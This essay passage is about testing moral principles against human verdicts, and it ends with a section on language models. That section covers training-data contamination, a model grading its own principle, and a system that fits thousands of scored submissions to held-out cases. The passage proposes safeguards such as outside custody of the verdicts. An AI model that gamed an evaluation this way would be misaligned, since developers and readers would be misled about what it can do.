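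In Kant's society, for example, the clause about the superiority of husbands would probably have done better than the simpler original formula. Judges from other societies might reveal a local bias like this one, but not the errors from universal rules of thumb that most concern Williamson. He compares these errors to a flaw in the design of an experiment, where other laboratories can repeat the experiment and get the same wrong result every time. He wants to add controls to thought experiments rather than give them up. In ethics, these controls could be pairs of cases that differ only in a suspect feature, such as physical contact, but they catch only biases that somebody has thought of.

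Even an unbiased test measures only how well a principle predicts people's judgments. That is enough if we want to describe their sense of justice, as Rawls at first did. A constructivist needs more, because the verdicts that matter to her are the ones people would give after the right kind of reflection, and surveys usually record first reactions. She could have the judges hear opposing arguments before they answer. A realist also needs some reason to think the judges are reliable.

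### When a language model takes the test

Published cases make poor tests for language models, as Haas and colleagues warned. If a developer has a model write a principle that fits ten of Kamm's verdicts and then tests the principle on an eleventh, the model may have learned that verdict in training, in which case it wasn't held out. In 2023 Danica Dillion and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios had a correlation of 0.95 with people's average ratings, but the scenarios came from published studies. New cases are better if they differ from published ones in more than the names and the type of vehicle.

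A test of a principle isn't independent if the same model supplies both the principle and the verdicts. If the model judges redirecting a danger acceptable, it will probably write a principle that permits this and then approve of redirection in the new cases too. It might have given the same verdicts without any principle, as the models did with the original labels in the experiment on chatbot answers. To check for this, a developer can have the model judge the cases with no principle, then with the opposite principle. If its answers hardly change, the principle isn't producing them. A fresh copy of the model would have the same biases, so the verdicts need to come from people, preferably those who haven't already asked the model about the cases.

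Someone other than the developer should keep the verdicts on the held-out cases. A system that receives its score after every attempt can submit thousands of principles and gradually fit them to those cases without ever seeing a verdict. An outside group could accept only one frozen principle per set of cases, or at least publish the number of attempts. Without that number, readers can't tell whether the chance of getting ten out of ten yes-or-no cases right by luck was 1 in 1,024 or more than half.
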